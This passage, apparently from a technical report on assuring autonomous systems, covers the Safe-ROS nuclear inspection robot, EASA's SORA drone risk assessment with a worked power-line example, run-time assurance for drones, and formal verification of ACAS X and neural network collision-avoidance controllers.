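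The check may have established even less. The environment code that Benjumea and colleagues published randomly supplies the belief "stopped" and no other. Unless another part of the environment supplies "too close", the agent never holds that belief during the check, and the property is true only because its condition never arises. Engineers can rule this out by also using the model checker to find a run in which the agent believes "too close".

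The property is also weaker than the original requirement in its timing. AJPF cannot express explicit times, so the team replaced "immediately" with "eventually". An agent that waited an hour before stopping would satisfy the formula.

### Proving the interceptor and testing the robot

The interceptor sits between the navigation software and the motors. The team modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Dafny proved that the interceptor outputs zero velocity if the safety system has requested a stop, and otherwise passes each command on unchanged.

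In the model, though, the interceptor produces an output only when it receives a new velocity command. If the navigation software sent a command to drive forward and then crashed, the proof would not show that a zero command reached the motors. The model also keeps a stop in force until a message cancels it, whereas the interceptor described in the paper lets the robot resume driving when stop messages cease. The proof therefore does not show whether the robot restarts safely.

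In a simulated nuclear waste store, the safety system stopped the robot so often that the team changed the path planner's settings. The safety system still had to step in several times afterwards, which supports the case for having it. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time, but the paper does not give the number of trials, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often the stop would fail. The team plans to inject faults and run larger simulations.

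Benjumea and colleagues concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job as their present agent. They chose an agent because they want later versions to do more, such as return to a door. Stopping is not always safe on a nuclear site, since a robot that halts beside a strong radiation source may be damaged and hard to recover. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that was designed to retrace its path and land if it lost its signal. Functions like these involve more decisions than stopping does, so there are more possible errors for model checking to find.

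### Contracts between components

A tool that suits the agent may not suit the interceptor, and the scanner needs a different tool from either. In modular verification, engineers choose a method for each component and write a contract that specifies what the component must guarantee if a given assumption is true. The contracts fit together when each component's guarantee satisfies the assumptions of the components that depend on it.

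In *Heterogeneous verification of an autonomous curiosity rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues added a decision-making agent to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover and verified the system's programs using different methods for different programs, some formal and some informal. Autonomy could help such a rover because radio messages between Earth and Mars take several minutes.

Farrell and colleagues report a similar mix of methods for a robot arm that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties in Dafny and checked others with run-time monitors. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately inserted. The tests also showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation.

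Writing contracts for Safe-ROS reveals a gap between two proofs. The interceptor's proof assumes that a stop message arrives, but the agent's proof guarantees only that the agent will believe "stopped", not that it will send the message. The agent's code does send one, so the robot will probably stop, but the two proofs together do not establish this. A better guarantee would be that whenever the agent believes "too close", it sends the stop message within a stated time.

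Times matter because the delays add up. Suppose the scanner completes a scan every 0.1 seconds, the agent takes up to 0.05 seconds to respond, and the interceptor waits up to 0.05 seconds for the next velocity command. The robot may then drive for 0.2 seconds before it starts to brake. At 0.5 metres per second it would cover 10 centimetres, twice the 5 centimetres at which the safety system reacts. Even at 0.25 metres per second it would cover the whole 5 centimetres before braking. Once the engineers put numbers in the contracts, they would see that they had to slow the robot or make the safety system react at a greater distance. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how the safety of the whole system follows from its parts.

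### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose a three-layer framework for deciding what kind of evidence each part of an autonomous system needs. The inspection examples below are illustrations.

| Layer | What it handles | Example from aviation | Example from nuclear inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Rapid adjustment to the surroundings | Autopilot | Keep to the planned path |
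| Rules | Decisions in normal situations, following explicit rules | Rules of the air | Leave if radiation exceeds a limit |
| Principles | Unexpected situations, or ones where breaking a rule may be justified | Airmanship | Choose between entering a forbidden area and blocking an emergency exit |

Engineers can test the reactions layer and analyse it with control theory. Model checking suits the rules layer, which includes the Safe-ROS agent. An explicit agent also lets investigators find out why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a speeding car. It may have the wrong speed limit in its records or may be speeding on purpose to avoid an accident, and these causes need different repairs.

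Fisher and colleagues suggest finding the rules by starting from the licence that a person would need for the same job. Engineers also have to write down abilities that nobody tests because every adult has them. A human inspector who saw water spreading across the floor would probably report it without being told to, but a robot needs a requirement to do so.

The principles layer is the most open to objection. It may conflict with the law. Fisher and colleagues note that drivers in Germany may not break the speed limit even to save a life, so a car that did so on principle would break the law. They also accept that no one can currently turn broad ethical recommendations into precise specifications, which leaves little for a model checker to check. The system must also first recognise that a situation is exceptional, which depends on beliefs that may be wrong for the same reasons as the belief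 "too close".

The framework also assumes that designers can separate the layers. A single learned system, like the surgical one that works directly from camera images, has no distinct set of rules to verify.

An inspection robot can avoid most of these difficulties if it stops and asks its operator whenever its rules don't cover a situation. But thick concrete walls can block a radio signal, so the engineers also need a rule for what the robot does when it gets no answer.

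## Small drones and the risk table that sets their evidence

A falling drone can kill someone on the ground, and a drone that strikes a crewed aircraft can bring it down. The likelihood of either depends on where the drone flies and how it is built. European regulators therefore assess the drone, its route, its airspace and its crew together as one operation.

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a procedure that converts the risk of a drone operation into a list of the evidence the operator needs. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it and sets out version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the EU version in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA applies to the "specific" category of flights, which lies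 between the low-risk "open" category and the "certified" category for the most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers.

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per ten million hours in airspace where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion hours where air traffic controllers separate them. EASA chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aviation does.

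### From a route to an assurance level

The operator first finds the intrinsic ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people below. These are the classes for the three smallest sizes:

| People per square kilometre | Type of area | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uninvolved people | Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 |
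| Under 5 | Remote | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | Lightly populated | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | Sparsely populated | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | Suburban | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | Dense city | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | Crowds | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The operator has to base the class on the most densely populated part of the route, including a buffer on either side where the drone might come down. Flying slowly does not lower the class, because an out-of-control drone may speed up.

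The number of people rises about tenfold with each row, and the crash area rises tenfold with each size column. EASA's 2023 draft *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* gives a crash area of 8 square metres for a drone of up to 1 metre and 80 for one of up to 3 metres. The larger drone's crash area contains 0.04 people on average where 500 people live per square kilometre, and 0.4 where 5,000 do.

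Mitigations can then lower the class. The operator may subtract one or two points if most people below are indoors and the drone could not break through a roof, one or two for restricting when or where it flies, one for having someone watch the ground, and one or two for a parachute or another way to soften the impact. As a rule, each point should reflect a 90% cut in risk. If the final class is above 7, the operation is outside SORA and the operator has to consider the certified category.

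Air risk has four classes, from *a*, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to *d*, where the drone is most likely to meet one. If the pilot or observers along the route keep the drone in sight, the class drops by one, though never to *a*. A drone that flies out of sight without observers needs some other way to avoid traffic, and the performance required rises with the class. In class *b*, below 500 feet, the drone may need to do little more than descend quickly.

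Together, the ground and air classes give the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL:

| Air risk class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| *b* | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| *c* | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| *d* | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

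A SAIL applies to the whole operation, whereas an IEC 61508 integrity level applies to a single safety function. The higher the SAIL, the less often the operator is allowed to lose control of the drone.

The SAIL then sets how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 operational safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. Each objective has a level of robustness, which combines integrity (how much the measure reduces the risk) with assurance (how certain that reduction is). Robustness is the lower of the two, so an excellent parachute with no evidence that it works has low robustness.

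| Assurance | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Declare that the measure is good enough |
| Medium | Declare it and normally supply the evidence |
| High | Have the aviation authority, or a body it designates, verify it |

### One drone over farmland and over a town

Suppose a company wants to inspect two power lines with a drone that is 1.5 metres across and can fly at 20 metres per second. One line crosses sparsely populated farmland and the other crosses a town. The pilot cannot see the drone for most of the route. Suppose also that most people on both routes are indoors, that the drone could not break through a roof, and that the air risk class is *b* over the farmland and *c* over the town.

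| Step | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 500 | Under 5,000 |
| Intrinsic ground risk class | 5 | 6 |
| Reduction because people are indoors | 1 | 1 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 5 |
| Air risk class | *b* | *c* |
| SAIL | III | IV |
| Performance required for avoiding aircraft | Low | Medium |

Ten of the 17 safety objectives are stricter over the town, and the other seven stay the same. The objectives below show the pattern:

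| Safety objective | Farmland, SAIL III | Town, SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Medium | High |
| Essential parts meet an airworthiness design standard | Not required | Medium |
| The design takes account of system safety and reliability | Low | Medium |
| The radio link suits the operation | Low | Medium |
| The drone can withstand bad weather | Medium | High |
| The crew has up-to-date training | Medium | Medium |
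| The operating procedures are sound | High | High |

The biggest change is in who checks the drone's design. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone meets the requirements. At SAIL IV, EASA has to examine the design and issue a verification report, and at SAIL V or VI the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does. Outside checks on the operator start earlier, at SAIL III, where the procedures need high robustness and somebody outside the company has to verify them, even for flights over farmland.

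The operator could avoid the design check by changing the operation. A parachute of medium robustness would lower the town's ground class from 5 to 4, but the SAIL would stay at IV because of the air risk. If the operator also posted observers along the route, the air class would drop to *b* and the SAIL to III. The authority could then accept the designer's own statement in place of the check. These changes would make a failure less likely to kill anyone, but they would not make the drone less likely to fail.

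SORA also covers the land beyond the buffer, in case the drone flies away. For both routes, low containment is enough if the surrounding area has fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of 40,000 or more is within a kilometre of the operation. Low containment means the drone should leave its permitted volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or that no single failure likely to occur during its working life could make it leave. For high containment, the rate is once in 10,000 flight hours. The same surroundings can require stronger containment at SAIL II than at SAIL IV, because there is less confidence at a lower SAIL that the drone will stay under control.

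Flight tests can replace some of the design evidence at the lower levels. EASA sets minimums of 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III, all without a loss of control. As in the surgical example, 3,000 hours without a failure give 95% confidence in a failure rate below one per 1,000 flight hours. On the same pattern, SAIL IV would need 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous flight by one drone. EASA considers the method not feasible at SAIL IV or above.

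### Whether autonomy changes the result

If the company switched to a drone of the same size and speed that used a learned component to choose its own path and landing place, the ground class, the air class and the SAIL would all stay the same. None of the tables above takes the degree of automation as an input, although EASA anticipates drones so automated that a remote pilot cannot intervene.

Autonomy has little effect elsewhere in the procedure. At SAIL II, EASA gives extra guidance on novel or complex designs with little operating experience. Losing sight of the drone makes it harder to reduce the air risk, but this applies equally to a drone that a pilot steers by video.

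There are good reasons to leave autonomy out. A person under a falling drone is in the same danger whether a pilot or a program chose its path. SORA's limit on losing control covers every cause, so a designer who removes a common pilot error by automating the task gets credit for it. If the new software is less reliable, the operator should need more evidence anyway to show that the drone meets the limit. Regulators also don't have to choose a scale of autonomy when none is generally accepted.

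That last argument is weak up to SAIL III because the authority may accept the designer's statement. A designer can analyse a program that follows fixed waypoints fairly thoroughly, but may believe that a learned component is reliable without knowing how it behaves in low sun or over snow. The authority may accept the same form of statement for both.

The safety objectives also reflect drones with pilots. Six of the 17 concern the crew's training, fitness and coordination, protection against human error, or the controls that people use. None deals specifically with whether software recognises its surroundings and makes good decisions. EASA describes the list as objectives that have historically kept drone flights safe, so it covers designs with a short history less. The definition of "in control" is also awkward for a drone without an active pilot, because it depends on the remote crew being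 able to manage the situation.

Some of the statistics may not suit autonomous drones either. The calculation behind the test hours treats losses of control as random events with a steady rate, but a software error may make every drone with that software fail whenever the same conditions arise. EASA requires the tests to cover the full range of intended conditions, but for a learned component it is hard to know which differences in conditions matter. SORA also uses the average population of the surrounding area because it assumes that a drone that flies away goes in a random direction. A drone with a wrong destination in its memory might instead fly straight to a crowded area.

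These objections are stronger against the evidence SORA accepts than against the levels it assigns. Harm and exposure are a reasonable basis for deciding how confident an authority should be, but reaching that confidence requires different evidence for a learned component than for a fixed program.

### Where the rules stand

EASA published SORA 2.5 on 29 September 2025, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Norway, which follows the EU drone rules, accepted applications under the previous version until 31 March 2026.

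The UK has its own version, UK SORA, which took effect on 23 April 2025, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). It replaced the Operating Safety Case, as FlightGlobal reports, and the regulator has approved the engineering consultancy AtkinsRéalis as its first outside assessor of drones. Under the regulator's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, it assumes that an application using UK SORA meets the JARUS safety target. It is still working with JARUS on newer accident data to validate the assumptions behind that target, so the numbers may change.

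In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly out of their operator's sight (CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*). In November 2026, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Skyways permission to fly from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026)).

The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal has five categories of population density. An operator with a permit could fly in the three least dense, while the two densest would require an operating certificate, which brings more oversight. The manufacturer would declare that the drone's design complies with industry standards that the FAA accepts, and would not need a type certificate (DLA Piper (2025)).

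The proposal therefore also ties the level of oversight to the people the drone flies over. But it favours automation, with simplified controls and little manual flying. Operators objected to this in public comments, which DLA Piper (2025) summarised in October 2025 under a heading about a prohibition on manual control.

The most disputed part of the proposed Part 108 rule is who gives way. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the densest areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A pilot cannot easily yield to a small drone that is hard to see, so avoiding a collision depends largely on whether the drone can detect the aircraft. The FAA reopened the comment period to ask about this (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*).

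The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a presidential order had set for the final rule, according to DroneXL (2026). The rule has been under White House review since 10 July. Ryan reported on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, that the review was still going on.

### Letting unverified software fly inside a boundary

Run-time assurance is one way to obtain stronger evidence for an autonomous drone without verifying all of its software. A complex controller, which may include learned components, normally flies the drone. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the drone could still stop before it reaches a boundary. If there is barely enough room left, the monitor switches control to a simple recovery controller that engineers have verified. The proof can therefore leave out any neural network in the complex controller, whereas some researchers try to prove properties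 of the network itself.

For a drone that can brake in a straight line, the complex controller may keep flying while:

*d* > *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here *d* is the measured distance to the boundary, *v* is the speed towards it and *a* is the rate at which the drone can brake. The delay *τ* includes the interval between checks and the time needed to switch controllers, and *e* is the largest expected error in the measured distance. The monitor must switch as soon as the condition fails.

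At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the drone covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 22.5 metres. With an allowance of 3 metres for position error, the monitor has to switch 33 metres from the boundary. At half the speed, the distance would be about 12 metres.

The formula assumes that the drone does not speed up during the delay. Unverified software might command it to speed up, so engineers have to allow for the worst possible command. A strong tailwind could also weaken the braking.

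| Conditions at 15 metres per second | Distance needed in metres |
|---|---|
| Steady speed, normal braking | 33.0 |
| Complex controller accelerates at 4 m/s² throughout the delay | 39.9 |
| Steady speed, but a tailwind reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 48.0 |

The largest distance gives more protection but makes the recovery controller interrupt more flights, much as the safety system kept stopping the nuclear inspection robot.

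The standard for this arrangement is ASTM International's F3269. The 2017 edition covered drones, and the 2021 edition extended the method to aircraft in general. The standard lets engineers use a complex function they cannot fully verify, provided that the monitor, switch and recovery function are dependable enough for the hazard.

Run-time assurance fits well with SORA's containment requirement. SORA surrounds the normal flying area with a contingency volume, where the drone should turn back or land safely. If the monitor acts at the inner edge, this volume needs to be as wide as the switching distance. If the drone still crosses the outer edge, the operator must end the flight immediately, and the buffer on the ground gives the drone room to fall.

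The choice of recovery action also affects the SAIL evidence. A drone that turns back and resumes its flight has stayed under control, but an unplanned motor shutdown counts as a loss of control, even inside the permitted volume. A monitor that cuts the power in every uncertain case might therefore prevent every fly-away and still leave the operator with too many losses of control.

### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

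The monitor can only compare the boundary with the position it receives. Suppose satellite navigation places the drone 10 metres further from the boundary than it really is. The monitor switches to the recovery controller at a measured distance of 33 metres, when the true distance is 23. The drone needs 30 metres to stop, so it crosses the boundary by 7 metres, even though both components worked as designed.

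Sharing a receiver between the monitor and the complex controller creates the same weakness as the inspection robot's shared scanner. A separate receiver protects against a fault in one receiver, but not against jamming or a reflected signal that affects both. A different kind of sensor, such as a camera that tracks the ground, is more likely to give readings that conflict with a false position. The monitor can switch when the readings conflict, and it should also switch if position data stops arriving.

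The recovery controller then needs an action that does not depend on the faulty sensor. Without a position estimate, the drone cannot fly home. It may be able to descend using an altimeter and motion sensors, but it will drift with the wind and could land on a road. Engineers therefore have to verify the recovery action with only the sensors that would remain after the fault, as well as with all sensors working.

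A fixed boundary stays where the engineers put it, but helicopters move and a new crane may be missing from the map, so the monitor has to detect both during the flight. If it misses one, it won't hand over control.

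## Aircraft collision avoidance and proofs about a neural network

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them. Wrong advice can kill everyone on board both aircraft, but researchers can describe the whole task with a few numbers, such as the distance between the aircraft, their heights and their speeds. They can therefore define safe advice mathematically, even when a neural network gives it.

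### How ACAS X chooses its advice

After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the FAA developed TCAS, a collision avoidance system. Its successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) studies the version for large aircraft, which gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". This version is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

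ACAS X relies on a large table. For each combination of distance, heights, speeds and previous advice, the table holds a score for every piece of advice the system could give next. Engineers computed the scores from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an alert carries a small one because pilots will not accept a system that interrupts them too often. If the penalties were 10,000 and 1, for example, an alert would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries and picks the advice with the best score.

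ACAS Xu is the version for drones, and it advises turns. In a prototype, 45 small neural networks replace the table. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and produces five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 have only about 585,000 in total. But the networks only approximate the table, so they could give unsafe advice where the table's advice was safe.

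### Proving where advice is safe

For each piece of advice, Jeannin and colleagues worked out which positions of the other aircraft will not lead to a near collision if the pilot obeys. For example, a pilot in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more while another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height, closing the gap at 800 feet per second. If the pilot immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the minimum the designers assume, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The gap shrinks by about 4,400 feet in that time, so the advice is safe if the two aircraft start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the aircraft must start about 8,900 feet apart.

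The pilot may also climb faster than the minimum, which takes the aircraft further above the other one, so the slowest permitted climb marks the edge of the safe region. Jeannin and colleagues proved their regions correct in differential dynamic logic, which Kouskoulas and colleagues used for the surgical tool. The proofs cover every pilot response within the limits, but assume that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.

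They wrote each region in two ways. One version describes all future moments of the encounter, which made the proof easier. The other is a set of formulas that a computer can quickly apply to a table entry. They proved the two versions equivalent.

### Comparing the table with the proof

Jeannin and colleagues then checked version 13 of the ACAS X table at all 648 billion combinations for which it stores scores. This took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. They used a strict test, in which the advice had to be safe even if the pilot followed it indefinitely, and a looser one, in which a later change of advice could restore safety. The ranges below cover 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

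| Test | States checked | Table's advice failed, but other advice would have passed | No advice passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed indefinitely | 196 billion | 7.5% to 7.9% | 5.3% to 6.9% |
| Safe if a later change can correct it | 648 billion | 0.005% to 0.14% | 1.7% to 2.2% |

These are shares of table entries, not of flights, and many of the entries describe encounters that rarely happen. The strict test also counts cases as failures when ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Some other failures are harmless because advice can be safe even outside the region where the proofs show it to be safe.

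Other failures were real faults. In one, two aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and due to pass each other in 20 seconds. One was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, while the other was 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500. Without advice, the climbing aircraft would have passed about 560 feet above the other. The table advised the climbing aircraft's pilot not to climb. If the pilot had levelled off at once and received no further advice, the two aircraft would have passed about 30 feet apart.

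The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour through simulation and was correcting it. The proof's advantage was a precise test for every entry. But Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a test rather than a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between entries and they checked only the entries. They also assumed that the system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later used a logic for games, in which opposing players choose their actions.

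### How a solver proves a property of a network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In the ACAS Xu networks, the neurons in the hidden layers are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged ("on") and replace a negative sum with zero ("off"). The rest of the network is linear, and standard algorithms handle linear problems well. The ReLUs are harder to handle because each has these two cases.

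For example, a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

A = max(0, *x* + 0.5)

B = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

The output is A + B, and the property is that the output always stays below 2. A quick check of each neuron alone finds that A and B can both reach 1.5, so the output might be as high as 3. This is too pessimistic because A is high only when B is low. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases:

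| A | B | Inputs | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | 0.5 to 1 | *x* + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Off | On | −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 − *x* | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | None | Impossible | None |

The output never exceeds 1.5, so the property holds for every input, including the infinitely many that testing would miss. If the limit were 1.4, the solver could return *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

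Two ReLUs have four on/off combinations, ten have 1,024, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Solvers avoid most of the splits. For instance, if *x* lies between 0.6 and 1, A is always on and B is always off, so the solver has only one case to check.

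The solver in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. It treats the ReLU's input and output as separate numbers that may temporarily be inconsistent, then corrects the inconsistencies. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many ReLUs never need to be split.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers, using ten properties. A property might require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The solver could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few did not finish.

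The same networks are now an easy problem in the yearly VNN-COMP competition, in which tools try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems test four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each. The property held in 139 problems and failed in 47. One of the three tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Part of the improvement comes from faster computers, since most of the leading tools run on graphics processors.

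The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. These were some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
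| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters does not determine how hard a problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, which can leave most of the network's ReLUs fixed on or off. The transformer problems involve more complicated operations, and the people who proposed them had removed the easy ones. For the same reason, the 94% does not predict how often a tool would succeed on a new network.

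Engineers also have to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one case from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties held, far more than the winner could prove. But the proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported "holds" every time might have received the same score. The competition therefore could not establish whether ACT's answers were correct.

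The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users would not need to trust the tool itself, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, but the computer on a drone rounds the result of each calculation. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. The order of the additions can change a network's output, and different chips and programs use different orders.

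This matters when two scores are nearly equal. If a proof shows that the score for "clear of conflict" is always higher than another, but only by a millionth, rounding could reverse the order and change the advice. Ladner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with counterexamples. The organisers run each one on a fixed version of the software and don't penalise output errors of up to 0.0001, but they concede that borderline cases may give different results on another system.

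Engineers can require a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, or use a solver that accounts for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it does so for calculations on ordinary processors. In either case, the proof must match the arithmetic used by the aircraft's computer.

### From the network to the whole flight

Katz and colleagues checked properties of the network's output at a single moment. A network can satisfy such properties and still cause a collision. Suppose it alternates between "turn left" and "turn right" every second as a drone approaches another aircraft. The network never advises "clear of conflict", so the earlier example property holds, but the drone keeps flying almost straight ahead.

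Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connect the network to the motion of the aircraft in three steps:

1. They start with a rule for which actions are permitted in each situation, much like the safe regions for ACAS X, and a proof that any controller that follows the rule keeps the system safe.
2. They turn the rule into a property of the network.
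3. A solver checks that the network always chooses a permitted action.

If both proofs succeed, the controlled aircraft stays safe indefinitely in the model. Teuber and colleagues analyzed a network that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice, proving it safe in some scenarios and identifying the unsafe situations in others.

The rules often have curved boundaries because an accelerating aircraft follows a curve, but most network solvers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore divide the curved problem into simpler ones that these solvers can handle. The competition's new file format also allows non-linear properties, and in 2026 the winner solved all 50 problems in a non-linear set about adaptive cruise control.

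The combined proof still has a reality gap, because it doesn't apply if the other aircraft turns when the model assumes straight flight, or if the network receives the wrong positions or speeds. Engineers could also use the same rule in run-time assurance to decide when to switch away from the network.

### Why the method does not extend easily to cameras

Each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network has a physical meaning, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is close ahead" as numerical limits on those inputs. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs, and no single input represents a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be partly hidden behind a van, bent over a pram or wearing a costume, while a poster of a person is not a pedestrian. Nobody has a formula that separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that do not. Without one, even a much faster solver could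 not check that a network detects every pedestrian.

Engineers often respond by proving robustness instead. They start with a labelled image and prove that small changes to its pixels cannot change how the network classifies it. This protects against some kinds of noise and tampering, but the proof covers only images very similar to the original, and a person still has to supply the label.

Even this limited property can be hard to achieve. In the traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no tool proved a single network robust, although the most accurate network recognised 96% of ordinary German test images. Training a network for robustness helps, but usually reduces its accuracy. One network trained this way classified 57% of a set of small test photographs correctly. When pixels could change by up to 8 levels out of 255, α,β-CROWN could prove the network's answer both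 correct and robust for only 35% of the photographs. Tools did much better on networks that recognise objects in rooms, where the winner solved 99 of 100 problems, but the camera in those problems moved by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach is to model the camera. Researchers did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They trained a generator network to produce images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined it to the steering network, so the combined network has four inputs and engineers can state properties in terms of the aircraft's position. Nine tools solved all 60 of the competition's problems about this network. The results apply to a real aircraft only if the generator can produce every image the camera might capture. For example, a generator trained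 on images of dry taxiways might never produce an image of a wet one.

Engineers can also measure how often the detector makes mistakes and use that rate as an assumption in a proof about the rest of the system, as Webster and colleagues did with the handover robot's sensors. This can greatly understate the risk if they treat mistakes in consecutive images as independent, because those images are nearly identical. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and the misses are independent, it will miss the pedestrian in ten images in a row about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If whatever hides the pedestrian in one image also hides them in the next nine, the chance is close to 1%.

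These approaches can complement each other. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes and cables. Researchers verified properties of the networks that label the sonar images, separately verified parts of the vehicle's closed-loop behaviour, and added run-time monitoring.

### What aviation regulators accept

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Its formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with proof. The proof method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary. The errors in the competition show why a manufacturer would need separate evidence that a network solver is sound.

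Even with a proof, the wider certification problem would remain. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but a network's parameters come from training, and no particular parameter implements a particular requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines why existing standards are not reliable for AI and lists the concerns a new standard has to address.

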